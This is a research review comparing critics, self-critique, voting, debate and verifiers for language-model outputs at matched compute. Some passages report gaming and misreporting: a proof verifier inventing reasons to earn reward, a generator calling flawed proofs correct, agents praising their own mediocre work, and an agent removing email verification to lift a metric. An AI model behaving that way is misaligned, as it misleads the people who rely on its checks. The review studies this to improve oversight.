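Training models to reason made them better at critiquing other model families' solutions but worse at critiquing their own. This may be because reasoning models already do much of the checking while they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors that the same model can recognise on a second check. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

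However, the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using a critic from a different family. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the strongest tested, so when they judged other families, they were mostly judging weaker models, which have more room for improvement. Suppose a critic rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, regardless of which model wrote them. Its gain is 25 points for a generator that is right half the time, but only six points for one that is right 90% of the time.

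It is also hard to tell from small samples whether judges favor answers from models in their own family. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 pairings among Qwen-based models showed a preference for the related model's answers. If each pairing were a coin toss, nine or more would show that preference about 7% of the time.

How much a critic helps also depends on the task. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on maths, Sudoku and logic problems, where answers are easier to check, than on factual questions. Checking a fact usually requires the same knowledge as answering the question, so a critic from another model family helps only if it knows that fact.

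### Evidence from outside the model

An external check is the most independent kind, because its result doesn't depend on any model's judgement. In *CRITIC* (2023), Gou, Shao and colleagues let a model use a search engine or run code while it reviewed its own answer. They also ran the review without the tool, which shows how much the outside evidence added. The table gives ChatGPT's averages across three sets of factual questions, scored by overlap with the reference answers, and across three sets of maths problems, which it solved by writing programs.

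| Task | First answer | Review without the tool | Review with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (search engine) | 62.1 | 64.4 | 69.8 |
| Maths problems (running code) | 76.5% | 82.0% | 83.5% |

About 70% of the gain on factual questions disappeared without the search engine, while most of the gain on maths problems remained. An external check helps only with the errors it can detect. Running a program reveals a crash or an absurd result, but a program based on a misreading of the problem can still run without error.

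Decisive evidence helps only if the critic can apply it. Jin and colleagues asked five of their models to judge claims about whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre, or above or below it. The models were correct 48% of the time with no extra information and 44% of the time when the prompt gave the region's position on the irrelevant axis. When it gave the position on the relevant axis, they were correct only 57% of the time, though they should have needed only to compare one number with the midpoint.

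*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) compared evaluators with different evidence. An agent edited a sign-up page over six cycles to attract more simulated users, and after each edit an evaluator decided whether to keep the change. One evaluator relied on the agent's report. Another was a stronger model that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third read the simulator's count of sign-ups, which the agent could not access. The page started with 33 sign-ups, and each evaluator had three runs.

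| Evaluator | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improvements rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| Simulator's count | 0% | 0% | 113 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because that evaluator accepted a change only if the count rose. The stronger model's row is the informative one. That model approved a page with a new banner and a list of benefits as clean and easy to use, but sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The model could measure the page's size but could not determine how much size mattered to these simulated users.

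The same model made no mistakes on a second task, where success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field and keeping the page to 40 to 80 words. A critic that reads only the work can therefore be enough when the work contains everything needed to judge it. The experiment is small. Its simulator also follows its own formula, so a model's knowledge of real users may have helped less than it would on a real website.

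An outside measure can also be too narrow. In one case, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses, and sign-ups rose. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. This counted as a false rejection, but the owner of a real website might have agreed with the model.

### What a weak but independent critic can add

Since strong models seem to make similar mistakes, a weaker but less similar critic might be more useful than its accuracy suggests. Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 four-option questions correctly, a critic answers 60 correctly, and their errors are independent. If the critic again accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts 54 right answers and about one wrong one. An accepted answer is then 98% likely to be right, compared with 90% before the check.

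The critic's rejections are much less useful, because 36 of the 45 answers it rejects are right. Replacing the rejected answers with the critic's own would turn many correct answers into wrong ones, but the rejections could be used to choose which answers get a slower or more expensive check.

Even this benefit depends on the critic's errors being independent of the generator's, and a weak model usually gets wrong the questions that a strong one does. Suppose the critic fails on nine of the ten questions the generator gets wrong and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those nine. It then accepts 59 right answers and about five wrong ones, so 92% of accepted answers are right, which is barely better than with no critic.

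A weak critic that judges by solving the problem itself also can't recognise a right answer when its own answer is wrong. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, each judge underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. The limit is less severe where checking is much easier than solving, as with a Sudoku grid.

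Weak models sometimes have knowledge that stronger ones lack. Goel and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion, across 15 language tasks. The larger models gained most where the two had initially made different errors. The small models also correctly answered some questions that the larger models got wrong even after training on the true answers. When trained on the small models' answers instead, the larger models got 42% of these questions right. Some of that could be ordinary variation between training runs, and a model may gain more from thousands of a weak model's labels than from a single critique.

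A crude external check can still help a great deal. When Park and Choi removed the sign-up figures from the feedback and told the agent only whether each change had been accepted, the page finished with 110 sign-ups on average, compared with 113 when the agent saw the figures.

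## Whether the gain is only added compute

A separate critic requires extra model calls, and extra calls can raise accuracy even without any criticism. Generator-critic systems may therefore gain only because they call the model more often, in which case using the same number of calls to generate independent answers and take a vote would work as well. Testing this requires a matched-compute comparison, which gives each method the same number of calls or tokens.

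### Voting among independent answers

Self-consistency is the usual way to use extra calls without a critic. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and ordinary code picks the most common answer.

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote is right 68% of the time with five answers and 73% with nine. If the model's chance is only 40%, voting lowers it to 32% and 27%. Voting helps when the model gives the right answer more often than any other answer, which can happen even if it is right well under half the time, as long as its wrong answers differ from each other.

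In a majority vote, no call sees another call's work, so a plausible but mistaken objection can change at most one vote. In a critique loop, the same objection can change the final answer. But voting also limits a valid objection to one vote, even when the majority is wrong.

### The cost of one critique loop

Take one loop of answer, critique and revision. Suppose the question is 200 tokens long and the model writes 400 tokens each time. Ignoring the short instructions, the loop costs:

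| Call | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 200 | 400 | 600 |
| Critique | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Revision | 1,000 | 400 | 1,400 |
| Whole loop | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |

An independent answer uses 600 tokens, so the loop uses as many tokens as five answers. It makes only as many calls, and writes only as many tokens, as three answers. If written tokens cost five times as much as read ones, the loop costs about as much as 3.5 answers. The fair baseline is therefore a vote among three to five answers, depending on which measure matters. If the loop stops whenever the critic approves, and the critic approves 80% of answers, average token use falls from the equivalent of 5 answers to 3.1.

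Figures from Huang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between self-correction and voting. In their main tests, GPT-3.5 scored about 75% on GSM8K after either one round of self-correction (three calls) or two (five calls). In a separate experiment, an earlier version of GPT-3.5 scored 82.5% with a vote among three answers and 85.3% with a vote among six. The two versions' single-answer scores were within a point of each other, so the change of version can't explain a gap that large.

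A comparison between a critic and voting needs to use the same model, questions, grading and full task instructions for both. If the critic can run code or search the web, the voting system needs a way to use those tools too. Hidden reasoning counts towards the compute used. Waiting time may also matter, because a model can write independent answers in parallel, while a critique can't start until the answer is written.

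A comparison cannot match every resource at once, so Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes choosing which resources to match before seeing the results, then applying a one-sided rule. Researchers can conclude that a system of communicating agents beats voting only if the vote used at least as much of the chosen resources. They can rule out a gain only if the vote did as well while using no more.

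### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or a judge then decides the final answer. Each copy acts as both generator and critic, so comparing debate with voting shows whether the exchange adds anything to the first answers.

Huang and colleagues made an early comparison in 2023, with three copies of GPT-3.5 on all of GSM8K. A single answer scored 76.7%.

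| Responses | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | – | 82.5% |
| 6 | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| 9 | 83.0% | 88.2% |

This form of debate was originally compared with a vote among three answers, which it narrowly beats. But a round of debate uses three more responses and improved on that vote by only 0.7 points, while adding three more independent answers to the vote improved it by 2.8 points. The second round of debate brought no further gain.

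Matching the number of responses also favours debate, because the debaters have to read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for how many independent answers cost the same number of tokens as a debate:

answers = K·T + (T − 1)·K·(K − 1)·r

Here K is the number of copies, T is the number of times each one answers, and r is the share of a single answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. Three copies answering three times each use as many tokens as 9 + 12r independent answers, or 15 if r is one half. The nine-answer vote therefore used fewer tokens than the debate it beat.

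Later results are mostly similar. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote among the copies' first answers, using seven benchmarks. The vote used less than half as much compute. On average, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% with a single answer, 74% with the best form of debate and 77% with the vote. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 62%, 70% and 72%.

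Qwen's gap comes from a set of arithmetic problems, on which the vote was right 99% of the time and the best overall form of debate 76%. Without that set, both methods score about 73% with Qwen, while with Llama the vote still leads by about two points. The evidence that debate does harm is therefore mixed, but its results clearly didn't justify the extra compute.

Choi and colleagues also explain this mathematically. They treat each copy's belief as a tally of answers, and each round adds the other copies' answers to the tally. If all the copies start with the same beliefs, the share of the right answer may drift up or down, but its expected value never changes. The same is true of the share of red balls in an urn when each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour.

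This model assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, which is what debate is supposed to change. It describes what happens if language models can't judge one another's arguments, but doesn't prove that they can't. When the researchers used the true answers to stop copies from abandoning right ones, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from 71% to 83%. Steering each copy towards the majority, which doesn't require the true answers, also improved the debates, but they still scored slightly below the plain vote.

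Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods with four models on nine benchmarks, using about six model calls per question. No method beat a single step-by-step answer in more than a fifth of the 36 pairings of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini, voting scored best on five of the seven benchmarks where the researchers used it. The debate methods that corrected many wrong answers also made many right answers wrong, while the more conservative methods did little of either.

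The same study reports that debate improves when each copy uses one of two models, chosen at random. The simplest debate method averaged 74.3% with GPT-4o-mini, 69.9% with Llama-3.1-70B and 76.7% with the mixture. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% with a single step-by-step answer, so the mixed debate was no better than one call to the better model. Zhang and colleagues compared the mixture with the average of the two models' single-answer scores, which makes the gain look larger than it is.

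*PACE* covers nine published studies of multi-agent systems. In 53 of the 123 cases where a system beat a single answer, it no longer won against a vote or another baseline that used several samples. Most of those 53 original wins were small enough to be due to chance, and six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the count doesn't show how often such gains disappear across the field.

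Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also compared debate with voting and counted the tokens each used, testing Llama-3.1-8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Five copies of the model debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debaters were unanimously wrong on 16.4% of the questions by the end, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Debate can therefore remove disagreement that a user could have used to spot a doubtful answer.

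### A result in favour of combining answers

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They used 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and up to about 20 times the compute needed for one answer. Besides debate, they tested mixture-of-agents. In this method, several model calls answer the question, a second layer of calls reads all the answers and writes new ones, and so on until a final call combines them.

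| Method | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 64.3% |
| Vote | 68.7% |
| Debate | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% |

The vote had stopped improving at about ten answers, so more samples would probably not have closed the gap. But each score has a margin of error of about three points and is the best result from several settings tried on the same questions. With the smaller Llama in the *PACE* experiment, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same amount of compute, so combining answers well may require a stronger model.

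The result does not support ordinary self-critique. Wunderlich and colleagues also tested repeated self-critique, which scored below a single answer at every budget. The methods that beat voting began with several independent answers, and later calls compared these instead of looking for faults in one answer alone.

### More answers or more checking

A system that has generated several answers can also use a critic to choose among them. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with voting. Their critic checks each solution several times, averages its verdicts and picks the solution with the highest score. In units of one solution, the cost is

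C = S·(1 + λ·V)

where S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. With 32 checks per solution, each twice as long as the solution, every solution costs 65 units. Four checked solutions then cost as much as a vote among 260.

Earlier studies compared the critic with voting at the same number of solutions and didn't count the compute used for checking, which made the critic look efficient. At equal compute, voting did better on small budgets and the critic did better on large ones. The table gives the compute the critic needed as a multiple of what voting needed to reach either the same result or voting's best result.

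| Model | Problems | To match voting | To beat voting | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained critic | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Nearly double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained critic | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted critic | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted critic | GPQA Diamond | – | 256× | 2.5% |
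| QwQ-32B, prompted critic | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

The test sets were small, so some of the gains mean little. A gain of 2.5% amounts to fewer than two of the 64 GPQA questions, and less than one of the 30 problems from AIME, a difficult school maths competition.

The critic overtakes voting because voting stops improving. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, this happened at about 128 solutions. If a model rarely reaches the right answer, drawing more samples won't make it the most common answer, but a good critic can still pick it out. That fits the larger gains on hard problems, where the critic improved on voting by up to 30%.

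The crossover also depends on the quality of the critic. A trained critic matched an untrained one with up to 16 times less compute, so better critics could overtake voting at much lower compute budgets. Even with a good critic, extra compute is best divided between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues estimate that the best use of ten times the compute is to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run 2.5 times as many checks on each.

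More checks can't remove a critic's consistent mistakes. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), models ranked 128 of their own solutions to each problem. Extra compute made the rankings steadier, but wrong solutions still scored above right ones. This bias would make up an estimated 91% to 99% of the ranking error as compute grows.

*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) makes the same point about majority voting over a critic's verdicts on maths solutions. On one of its tests, GPT-OSS-20B's score fell from 76.3% with single verdicts to 32.0% with voting. If these scores are accuracies, voting can't have caused the whole drop. The right verdict loses a majority vote only if half the samples or fewer give it. So even if every sample was right where the vote was right, and half were right everywhere else, the sampled verdicts were right at most 66% of the time. They must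 therefore have been less accurate than the single verdicts even before voting.

Comparing answers directly may be a better use of compute than scoring each one alone. In *V1* (2026), a model repeatedly merged its own solutions to the AIME 2025 problems and judged them in pairs to decide which to keep. It solved 28 of the 30 problems (93.3%). Merging alone took longer, and merging with solutions scored one at a time took longer still. Critics in self-critique loops usually have only one answer to judge, so they can't make this kind of comparison.

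### One agent or several on the same budget

A single call can also use extra compute by thinking for longer. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave one agent and several multi-agent designs the same limit on thinking tokens, which exclude the prompt and final answer. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on questions that require combining several facts. One design was a debate between two agents. Another had two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic that looked for pitfalls. The table gives average accuracy.

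| Thinking tokens | One agent | Debate | Solvers, extractor and sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 36.3% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.5% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 38.1% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 39.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

A limit of 100 tokens leaves hardly any room to reason. From 500 tokens upwards, the single agent beats debate on average, but its lead has almost gone by 10,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception on the harder of the two question sets. At a limit of 5,000 tokens, it scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% alone, which rose to 45.5% when the single agent was asked to analyse the question first. The limits were only caps, and the single agent usually used fewer tokens, so the table understates how well it did.

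Tran and Kiela explain the pattern with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. Agents write their messages from a context that the single agent already has, so the messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does. But the theorem guarantees the single agent an advantage only if it uses its context perfectly. When they replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a chain of agents did better than a single agent. This fits the evidence that a critic can judge better without the original conversation, even though it has less information.

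More elaborate systems often do worse. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design their own teams of agents, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The systems cost up to ten times as much as the baseline, a vote among five answers, though many of the designs amounted to little more than a vote. The only significant gains came from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the maths questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

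A system designed by experts did better. Jwalapuram and colleagues built a set of problems about share trades that require a model to find prices in long tables and work out when each investor reached a target. In the experts' system, one agent looked up the prices, another did the calculations, and ordinary code passed data between them and compared the results. This gave better value than voting with every model they tested on it except GPT-4o. The extra calls helped because each one handled a smaller task with a shorter input.

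### Work that has no answer to vote on

Voting requires answers that can match. Two sound proofs, reports or long programs are almost never the same, so there is no majority to find. Zhang and colleagues left programming out of their voting tests for this reason. This limit on voting is the best reply to the compute argument, because people often want critics for the kinds of work where voting isn't possible.

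Voting is possible for some code. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) describes functional majority voting, which runs each program on the same inputs, groups programs that behave alike and picks one from the largest group. This suits programming contests, where each problem has clear inputs and outputs. It is much harder to use for large changes to an existing product, and it doesn't help with proofs or reports.

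For open-ended work, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi suggests a different baseline, in which the model writes several independent drafts and another call reads them all and picks or combines them. That call is itself a kind of critic. So where voting is impossible, the choice is between critiquing one draft and comparing several, and even a sceptic who attributes the gain to added compute has to accept that some judgement is needed.

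There is little evidence on which works better. Choi and colleagues tried debate on news summarization and measured how much the summaries overlapped with reference summaries. The best single agent scored 27.6 and three rounds of debate scored 28.3, a difference too small to be conclusive. *FineVerify* (2026) tested multi-step searches whose final answers are short enough to vote on. On average, checking four search attempts in detail beat a vote among the same four, but the checks took extra compute, so the two methods may not have used the same total.

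### Gains that extra calls can't explain

Some experiments change how a model reviews its work without adding model calls. For example, GPT-5 rated its own bug fixes more accurately when Khullar and colleagues moved the rating to a new session. GPT-5 made the same number of ratings and read less text in the new session, so added compute can't explain the improvement.

Extra reviews can also fail to help. In Song's experiment, a second review in the original session did no better than the first and scored below a review in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports that a follow-up by Song found that another round of review raised false alarms by 62% and made the results worse overall. If only the number of calls mattered, the second round should have helped.

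Those results are about reviews, and a better review doesn't always produce a better answer than a vote would. The most direct evidence on answers comes from the model that Kumar and colleagues trained to correct itself. Its accuracy rose more when half of its samples were corrections than when all of them were independent attempts, but only after training that most models in these comparisons had not had.

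## Whether separate roles help because each can have its own instructions and training

People who build generator-critic systems often give a fourth explanation for why these systems work. They say a generator has to be bold and a critic severe, and that a single prompt can't make a model both at once. With two roles, a developer can tune each one without making the other worse.

Separate instructions can make the critic stricter, but the system judges better only if one of the roles also gets better at its job, either because its task is narrower or because training has improved it. A clean test would compare two specialised prompts with one combined prompt, using the same model and the same number of calls. Most of the evidence instead comes from working systems that changed several things at once.

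### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a system that builds complete web applications over several hours. Claude plays all three roles:

- The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full specification.
- The generator writes the application, one feature at a time.
- The evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would and grades it on several criteria. If any grade falls below a fixed threshold, the generator gets detailed feedback on what went wrong.

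The generator and evaluator agree on written criteria for a finished feature before the generator starts work on it. For a level editor, there were 27 criteria.

The developer separated the roles because agents confidently praised their own work even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. The separate evaluator was still lenient towards work written by a model, but tuning it to be sceptical proved "far more tractable" than making a generator critical of its own work.

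That tuning took several rounds. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious features. The developer read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote the prompt to prevent them. The evaluator's standard therefore came partly from the developer's judgement of its past mistakes. A generator might also have improved with as much tuning.

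In the design work, the developer gave the generator and the evaluator the same four criteria. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first designs were noticeably better than designs made without the criteria. So part of the gain came from telling the generator what good work looks like, which doesn't require a critic. Later versions generally scored higher, but the developer sometimes preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

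The developer asked the full system and a single agent to each build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The full system's games were playable, although one level had a wall the player couldn't get past. The full system cost over 20 times as much. It also had a planner and far more compute, so the comparison can't show how much the separate evaluator contributed. The evidence is also limited to one run of each at one company, judged by the developer.

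When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the developer cut the evaluator back to checks at the end of the build. The evaluator had become unnecessary on tasks the new model could do reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music program that cost $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record anything. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues that such systems are built on assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve.

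### Finding first and filtering later

The conflict between boldness and severity is easier to measure in code review. Recall is the share of real bugs that a reviewer reports, and precision is the share of the reviewer's reports that are real bugs. Suppose a code change contains 20 candidate bugs, 8 of them real.

| Reviewer | Reports | Real bugs reported | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
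| One cautious agent | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| Finder with no filter | 20 | 8 | 100% | 40% |
| Finder with a good filter | 9 | 7 | 88% | 78% |
| Finder with a weak filter | 8 | 4 | 50% | 50% |

The good filter keeps seven of the eight real bugs and removes 10 of the 12 false ones. The system then reports three more real bugs than the cautious agent, with almost the same precision. The weak filter keeps half of the real bugs and a third of the false ones, which makes the system worse than the cautious agent and more expensive. Splitting the work therefore helps only if a model is better at judging one suspected bug that has been described to it than at deciding what to report while it is still searching.

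Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a product built this way. Several agents read a proposed change in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks every reported problem against how the code behaves and removes false alarms. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs about $15 to $25.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* also advises developers not to have a reviewer filter issues while looking for them, because a reviewer told to "be conservative" may investigate just as thoroughly but leave out bugs below the stated bar. Precision typically rises, but recall can fall. Anthropic recommends prompting the reviewer to report every issue, including doubtful and minor ones, with a confidence level and a severity for a later step to use. If one agent has to both find and filter issues, Anthropic suggests a concrete threshold, such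 as any bug that could make a test fail, instead of a vague word like "important". The guide gives no figures for the effect of either prompt.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, written for a later model, repeats this advice for code review but tells developers to remove separate verification steps for the model's own work. It says the model already checks what it does, so the extra checks waste tokens without improving quality. Anthropic therefore doesn't recommend a separate critic for everything, although it sells a multi-agent reviewer.

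Anthropic's main result in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* is that the share of its pull requests (proposed code changes) with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. That figure doesn't measure how often the comments are right. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is closer to a measure of precision, but an engineer can ignore a wrong finding without marking it. Neither figure measures how many bugs the system missed.

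### Recall and precision in practice

Kodus' *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* reports both recall and precision. Kodus tested the code review tool it sells on pull requests from five real repositories with 136 known bugs. The standard set-up found 72 of them and raised 170 false alarms. Running the finder several times and merging the results found 84 and raised 328 false alarms. Recall rose from 53% to 62%, while precision fell from 30% to 20%. Each extra bug came with about 13 extra false alarms, though some of those may have been real bugs missing from the list.

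One test used a filter to remove the extra false alarms. Several verifiers tried to refute each finding, and the majority decided whether to keep it. The filter kept 52 of 83 real bugs (63%) and 159 of 294 false alarms (54%), which is only slightly better than discarding findings at random. Precision rose from 22% to 25%.

Kodus had more success changing the verifier's instructions. The verifier had been rejecting findings whenever it couldn't confirm them, including seven serious bugs in one run. Kodus changed the rule so that the verifier needed a concrete reason to reject a finding. This roughly doubled the recall of the finished reviews, but also let more false alarms through. Having separate roles helped because Kodus could relax the verifier without changing the finder, but the new rule mainly changed how readily the verifier rejected findings.

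Most changes to the finder's prompt, by contrast, had no effect beyond the normal variation between runs. In one case, the finder read the line that contained a security flaw and discussed related risks nearby, but didn't report the flaw because it failed to identify that the command on that line could send a network request. Telling a finder to be bolder doesn't supply this kind of missing information.

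Kodus decided that its filter needed evidence from running the code. Jin and Chen tested a filter like this on the code reviewers that had rejected so many correct programs. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions on a set of tests and could overturn the rejection. False rejections fell in all 15 pairings of model and benchmark, by 7.5 to 67 percentage points. But some of the tests came from the benchmark itself, so the filter had better evidence than most reviewers of new code would have.

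Different models may also suit different roles. CodeRabbit, another company that sells code reviews, found that GPT-5.6 Sol caught 69.7% of known issues, but only 31.6% of its comments were worth keeping. Claude Opus 5, at its extra-high effort setting, caught fewer issues but produced a cleaner set of comments. GPT-5.6 Sol might therefore work as the finder and Claude Opus 5 as the filter, though a model that is selective about its own findings may not be good at judging another model's.

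Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, went further and told some agents to disprove every candidate flaw. The surviving findings led to four entries in a public catalogue of security flaws and a change to the draft C++ standard. Outside experts accepted these findings, which is good evidence that the method can find real flaws, but it doesn't show how many real flaws the agents wrongly rejected.

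### A controlled test on proofs

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean test of this. Its method, OSVerify, uses one model in two roles. A proposer looks for possible errors in a mathematical solution, reading it first as a whole and then in progressively smaller parts. It is meant to find at least one serious error in every wrong solution, even if it also raises false alarms. A validator then sees the full solution and one proposed error, and decides whether the error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution.

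They compared this with a vote among 16 ordinary verdicts on the whole solution. They set each method's threshold so that the method rejected at most 5% of correct solutions, then measured the share of wrong solutions it rejected. The three test sets were Putnam100 (university competition problems), Hard2Verify (other competition problems) and FirstProof-Eval (research problems).

| Model | Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
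|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Vote | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proposer and validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Proposer and trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | Vote | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | Proposer and validator | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

Every method had the same limit on false rejections, so greater strictness can't explain these gains. Nor can independent errors, because one model played both roles. Extra compute is also an unlikely explanation, since OSVerify beat the vote at every token budget tested with GPT-OSS-120B on the research problems. The absolute figures probably overstate performance, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test, but they did this for the vote too.

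Some of the advantage could come from the proposer reading solutions in parts. One test isolated the validator's effect by adding a validator to an existing verifier that already checked proofs block by block. At the same limit on false rejections, this raised the share of wrong solutions rejected from 89.6% to 94.4%. Checking one specific objection therefore seems to help in itself, although this gain is much smaller than most of those in the table.

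Nie and colleagues then trained only the validator, using proposed errors labelled as serious or not. Their experiment is the best evidence for separate training. The validator improved most on competition problems like those in its training data, and by about four points on the research problems. On Hard2Verify, training had little room to help because the untrained validator already confirmed nearly all the errors the proposer could find. They didn't compare the trained validator with a whole-solution judge trained on the same material, so the experiment can't show that training a separate validator works better than training a single critic.

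With stronger models in both roles, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions held after revision.

*QED* (2026), a system that writes proofs for open problems, separates the prover from the verifier because sharing a context had led to circular reasoning. It also splits verification into a check of the proof's structure and a check of its details, because a model doing both at once gave too little attention to each. The verifier accepted 17 of the 214 candidate proofs in one set.

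### Training a verifier and checking its work

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier because their proof generator overrated its own work. When they asked the generator to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Reinforcement learning then trained the verifier to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with a larger reward for a closer prediction. However, the verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while inventing the reasons.

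To close the loophole, the researchers trained a meta-verifier, which checks whether the problems in the verifier's report exist and justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The reports' average quality rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores were as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier produced those quality ratings, so some of the rise could come from the verifier learning to match the meta-verifier's biases.

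The generator's training also rewarded honest self-assessment. For a response in the required format, the reward was

R = 0.76·s + 0.24·(1 − |s′ − s|)·m

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score and m is the quality of its self-assessment. If m is 1, the extreme cases are:

| Proof | Generator's own verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.00 |
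| Correct | Flawed | 0.76 |
| Flawed | Flawed | 0.24 |
| Flawed | Correct | 0 |

A generator rewarded only for correct proofs loses nothing by claiming that a flawed proof is correct. Under this rule, the false claim reduces its reward by 0.24. The rule also discourages the generator from writing a bad proof and admitting it, since that earns much less reward than writing a good one.

Shao and colleagues combined the two roles in one model by starting the generator's training from the verifier's weights. On the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and it scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. These results show that one model can learn to be bold in writing proofs and severe in checking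 them if its training rewards both, but they don't show how much the verifier's training contributed, because the model also used a great deal of compute.

### Aletheia's separate verifier

Aletheia, a mathematics research agent from Google DeepMind, has a generator, a verifier and a reviser, all built on the same Gemini model. They work in turn until the verifier approves a solution or the agent reaches its limit on attempts. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that they kept the verifier separate because the model could recognise flaws it had overlooked while writing, once they separated the finished solution from the reasoning behind it and added suitable prompts.

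They offer two possible reasons but don't test which is right. Training may encourage a model to guess or bluff when it is solving a problem, which would fit the view that generators and critics need different incentives. Or a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is, in which case a fresh context would be enough.

Aletheia did better than Deep Think, Google's system for exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel, when both used the same base model. On 30 olympiad-style problems, it scored 93% without tools, higher than Deep Think scored at any level of compute tested. This suggests the gain didn't come only from added compute, though the reviser and the prompts may have contributed as much as the verifier.

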